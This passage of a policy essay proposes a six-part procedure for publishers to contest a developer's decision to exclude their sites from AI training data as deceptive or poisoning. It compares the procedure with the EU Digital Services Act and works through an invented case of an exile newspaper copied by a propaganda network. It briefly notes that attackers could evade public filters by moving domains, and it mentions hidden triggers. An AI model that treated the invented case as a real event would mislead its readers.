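Developers have a reasonable security argument for keeping filters private, because an attacker can test planted pages against a public filter. But Graf and colleagues point out that nobody has yet measured how much more effective this makes an attack.

Developers should publish their standard for removing data but keep their detection signals private. For example, Graf and colleagues suggest comparing snapshots of a page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as a higher risk. If attackers knew which snapshots a developer compared, they could post on new pages that had no earlier snapshot. The developer could announce that it excludes comments planted by organised campaigns without revealing its comparison method. Honest site owners need to know which conduct is forbidden but don't need to know how the developer detects it.

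A public list of exclusions is easier to evade, because the operator of a propaganda network could look up its own sites and move to new domains. The developer could delay the list until the model was finished, but honest owners would then learn of a mistake too late to correct it. Early notice seems better, because a small newspaper that misses the deadline for corrections is left out of the model permanently, while a network that moves still has to build new sites and wait for crawlers to find them.

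The second objection is that lists and filters are trade secrets. This is convincing for quality classifiers and the balance of topics, which affect how capable a model is, but much weaker for a list of deceptive sites, since a company gains little if its rivals train on propaganda. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, suggest deciding what to disclose by asking who will use the information and for which decisions. Where secrecy is justified, an auditor could examine the filters, their thresholds and the list in confidence, while the public would see only how many of 1,000 randomly chosen exclusions the auditor thought unjustified.

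The value of a confidential audit depends on the auditor, and a company that chooses and pays its own may get a lenient one. The AI Office would be more independent, but the Commission has said that it will not check whether specific content went into a model.

The last objection is that nobody has a right to have their work used in training. That is true under current law, and many publishers want their work left out. It is a good argument against forcing developers to include anyone's work. But developers still shouldn't label a work as poisoning without evidence, just as a library that is free not to buy a book shouldn't record its author as a forger without evidence. Readers also have an interest, even if the author has no claim. The Commission lists the freedom to receive and impart information among the reasons for its template.

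### A procedure in six parts

No developer is known to offer authors a way to contest an exclusion from training data. The following procedure is one possibility, and a developer could adopt only parts of it.

1. **A written definition.** The developer treats a source as deceptive if one operator poses as several independent publishers, if its pages contain hidden triggers, or if it keeps presenting a document as genuine after learning that it is forged. It uses the word "poisoning" only when there is also evidence that the operator wanted to change a model.
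2. **Separate handling of disputed content.** Reviewers who look for deception do not judge whether a death toll is right. If the developer thinks a source is merely one-sided, it can label it or give it less weight, but may not record it as an attack.
3. **A log.** For every site excluded as deceptive, the developer records the date, the part of the definition that applied, the kind of evidence, and the models affected.
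4. **Notice.** The developer writes to the site's contact address before training begins, and provides a page where anyone can enter a domain name and see its status.
5. **Appeal.** The owner has 60 days to reply. A person who did not make the first decision reads the evidence and gives written reasons. As on Wikipedia, new evidence can reopen a closed case.
6. **Outside review.** An independent body hears a few difficult appeals each year and audits a random sample of all exclusions, including pages that the quality filter dropped.

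The log and the lookup page are probably the best place to start, because they require few resources and the other steps are of limited use without them.

### Comparison with the Digital Services Act

The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act already requires something similar when a platform removes a user's post. The platform must tell the user why and, unless it is one of the smallest, let the user file a complaint.

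| Step | What the Act requires for a removed post | What the procedure would require for an excluded site |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The facts, the rule the post broke, and whether software made the decision | The part of the definition and the kind of evidence, but not the detection signals |
| Exception | No reasons for deceptive, high-volume commercial content | No individual letters to obvious spam, though the lookup page still covers it |
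| Complaint | Free, for at least six months, and not decided by software alone | Free, for 60 days before training, and later for the next model |
| Outside review | A certified body, whose decision does not bind the platform | An independent body, with power to correct the log |
| Public record | Platforms send their reasons to a Commission database | The developer's log |

The Act almost certainly doesn't cover training data. It protects people who use a service to host or share their content, and the schoolteacher is not a user of the company that crawled her site. Her essay also stays online after the developer discards it. AI companies have duties under the Act for other parts of their business. Anthropic has published a content moderation report under it, which covers only certain aspects of Claude.ai.

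The Act can still affect a corpus indirectly. If she posts her essay on a large social network and the network deletes it, she can demand reasons and complain. If she wins, later crawls may find the essay again.

### An exile newspaper and its copies

In this invented case, journalists who fled their country run a news site with 5,000 articles. A propaganda network of 60 sites copies 4,000 of them and adds false paragraphs to some, so that its own stories look like independent journalism. The news site and several of the copies also use the same cheap hosting company. A developer's detector finds 61 sites with matching text and overlapping hosting, attributes them all to one operator, and excludes them.

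Under the definition, this is correct for 60 of the sites. For the newspaper, the detector found only that other sites share its text and host, which is not evidence of common control. A careful reviewer would notice this, but suppose the developer was processing thousands of sites and nobody checked.

The log lists the newspaper as "one operator posing as several publishers", based on "matching text and technical links". The editor receives the notice and appeals. She doesn't have to defend any articles, because the charge is about who runs the site. This matters because some of the copies contain false claims, and a reviewer who judged content might have blamed her for them.

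Her best evidence is that Common Crawl, which holds both versions of 300 articles, captured the newspaper's version first in 270 cases. This isn't conclusive, because a crawler can reach a copy before the original, so she adds original photographs and the email newsletters her readers received on the day of publication. A press freedom group confirms to the reviewer that it knows the newsroom, so she doesn't have to name her reporters. The reviewer spends four hours on the case and clears the newspaper.

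Clearing the newspaper may not restore all its articles. A deduplication rule like Olmo 3's would often keep the network's newer copies instead of the originals. If the developer deduplicates before removing the 60 sites, it deletes many of the originals as duplicates and then the copies as propaganda, so those articles disappear. Removing the sites first preserves the originals. The reviewer therefore has to check the order of the steps as well as the list. The network may also have new sites that nobody has flagged yet, so the developer should mark the newspaper as the original source.

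If the appeal succeeds after training has begun, the newspaper has to wait until the next model to be included in the training data, but the developer can restore it to the chatbot's search results the same day.

### Where the procedure would fail

Notice often fails to reach the people who most need it. A dissident may not publish a contact address, or may have abandoned the site after an arrest. The lookup page helps only those who think to check it. It could also hurt publishers, because a government could cite an entry as proof that a newspaper is a foreign operation. Until the appeal deadline has passed, the page should probably show only that a site is "under review".

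Appeals also favour organised applicants. A ministry with lawyers can contest the exclusion of all its 400 sites, and a propaganda network can submit hundreds of appeals written by a chatbot. The developer could limit each operator to one appeal, but the dispute is often about how many operators there are, as it would be for the schoolteacher's thirty pupils.

The workload depends on which removals the procedure covers. Suppose a developer excludes 20,000 sites as deceptive and 5% of them appeal. At four hours each, the 1,000 appeals would take 4,000 hours, a year's work for two or three people. Any leading company could staff that. But the first round of Olmo 3's filters removed about 214 billion pages. If owners appealed over one page in a million, the 214,000 appeals would occupy more than 500 people for a year. Individual appeals against ordinary filters are therefore impractical, and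 the audit of random samples has to take their place.

Because of this limit, a company could avoid giving reasons by adjusting its quality classifier until it drops the sites it would otherwise have called deceptive. The schoolteacher would then have no log entry and nothing to appeal. An auditor might catch this by comparing how often the classifier rejects pages from different countries or political camps, but a few hundred pages about one famine would hardly change those rates.

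Small developers could not run even the cheaper version, and many didn't make the exclusions themselves because they download a corpus that someone else has filtered. The organisation that publishes the corpus is better placed to keep the log and hear appeals. If a single appeal led it to restore the exile newspaper to a dataset that Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 share, the successors to both models could be trained on the newspaper.
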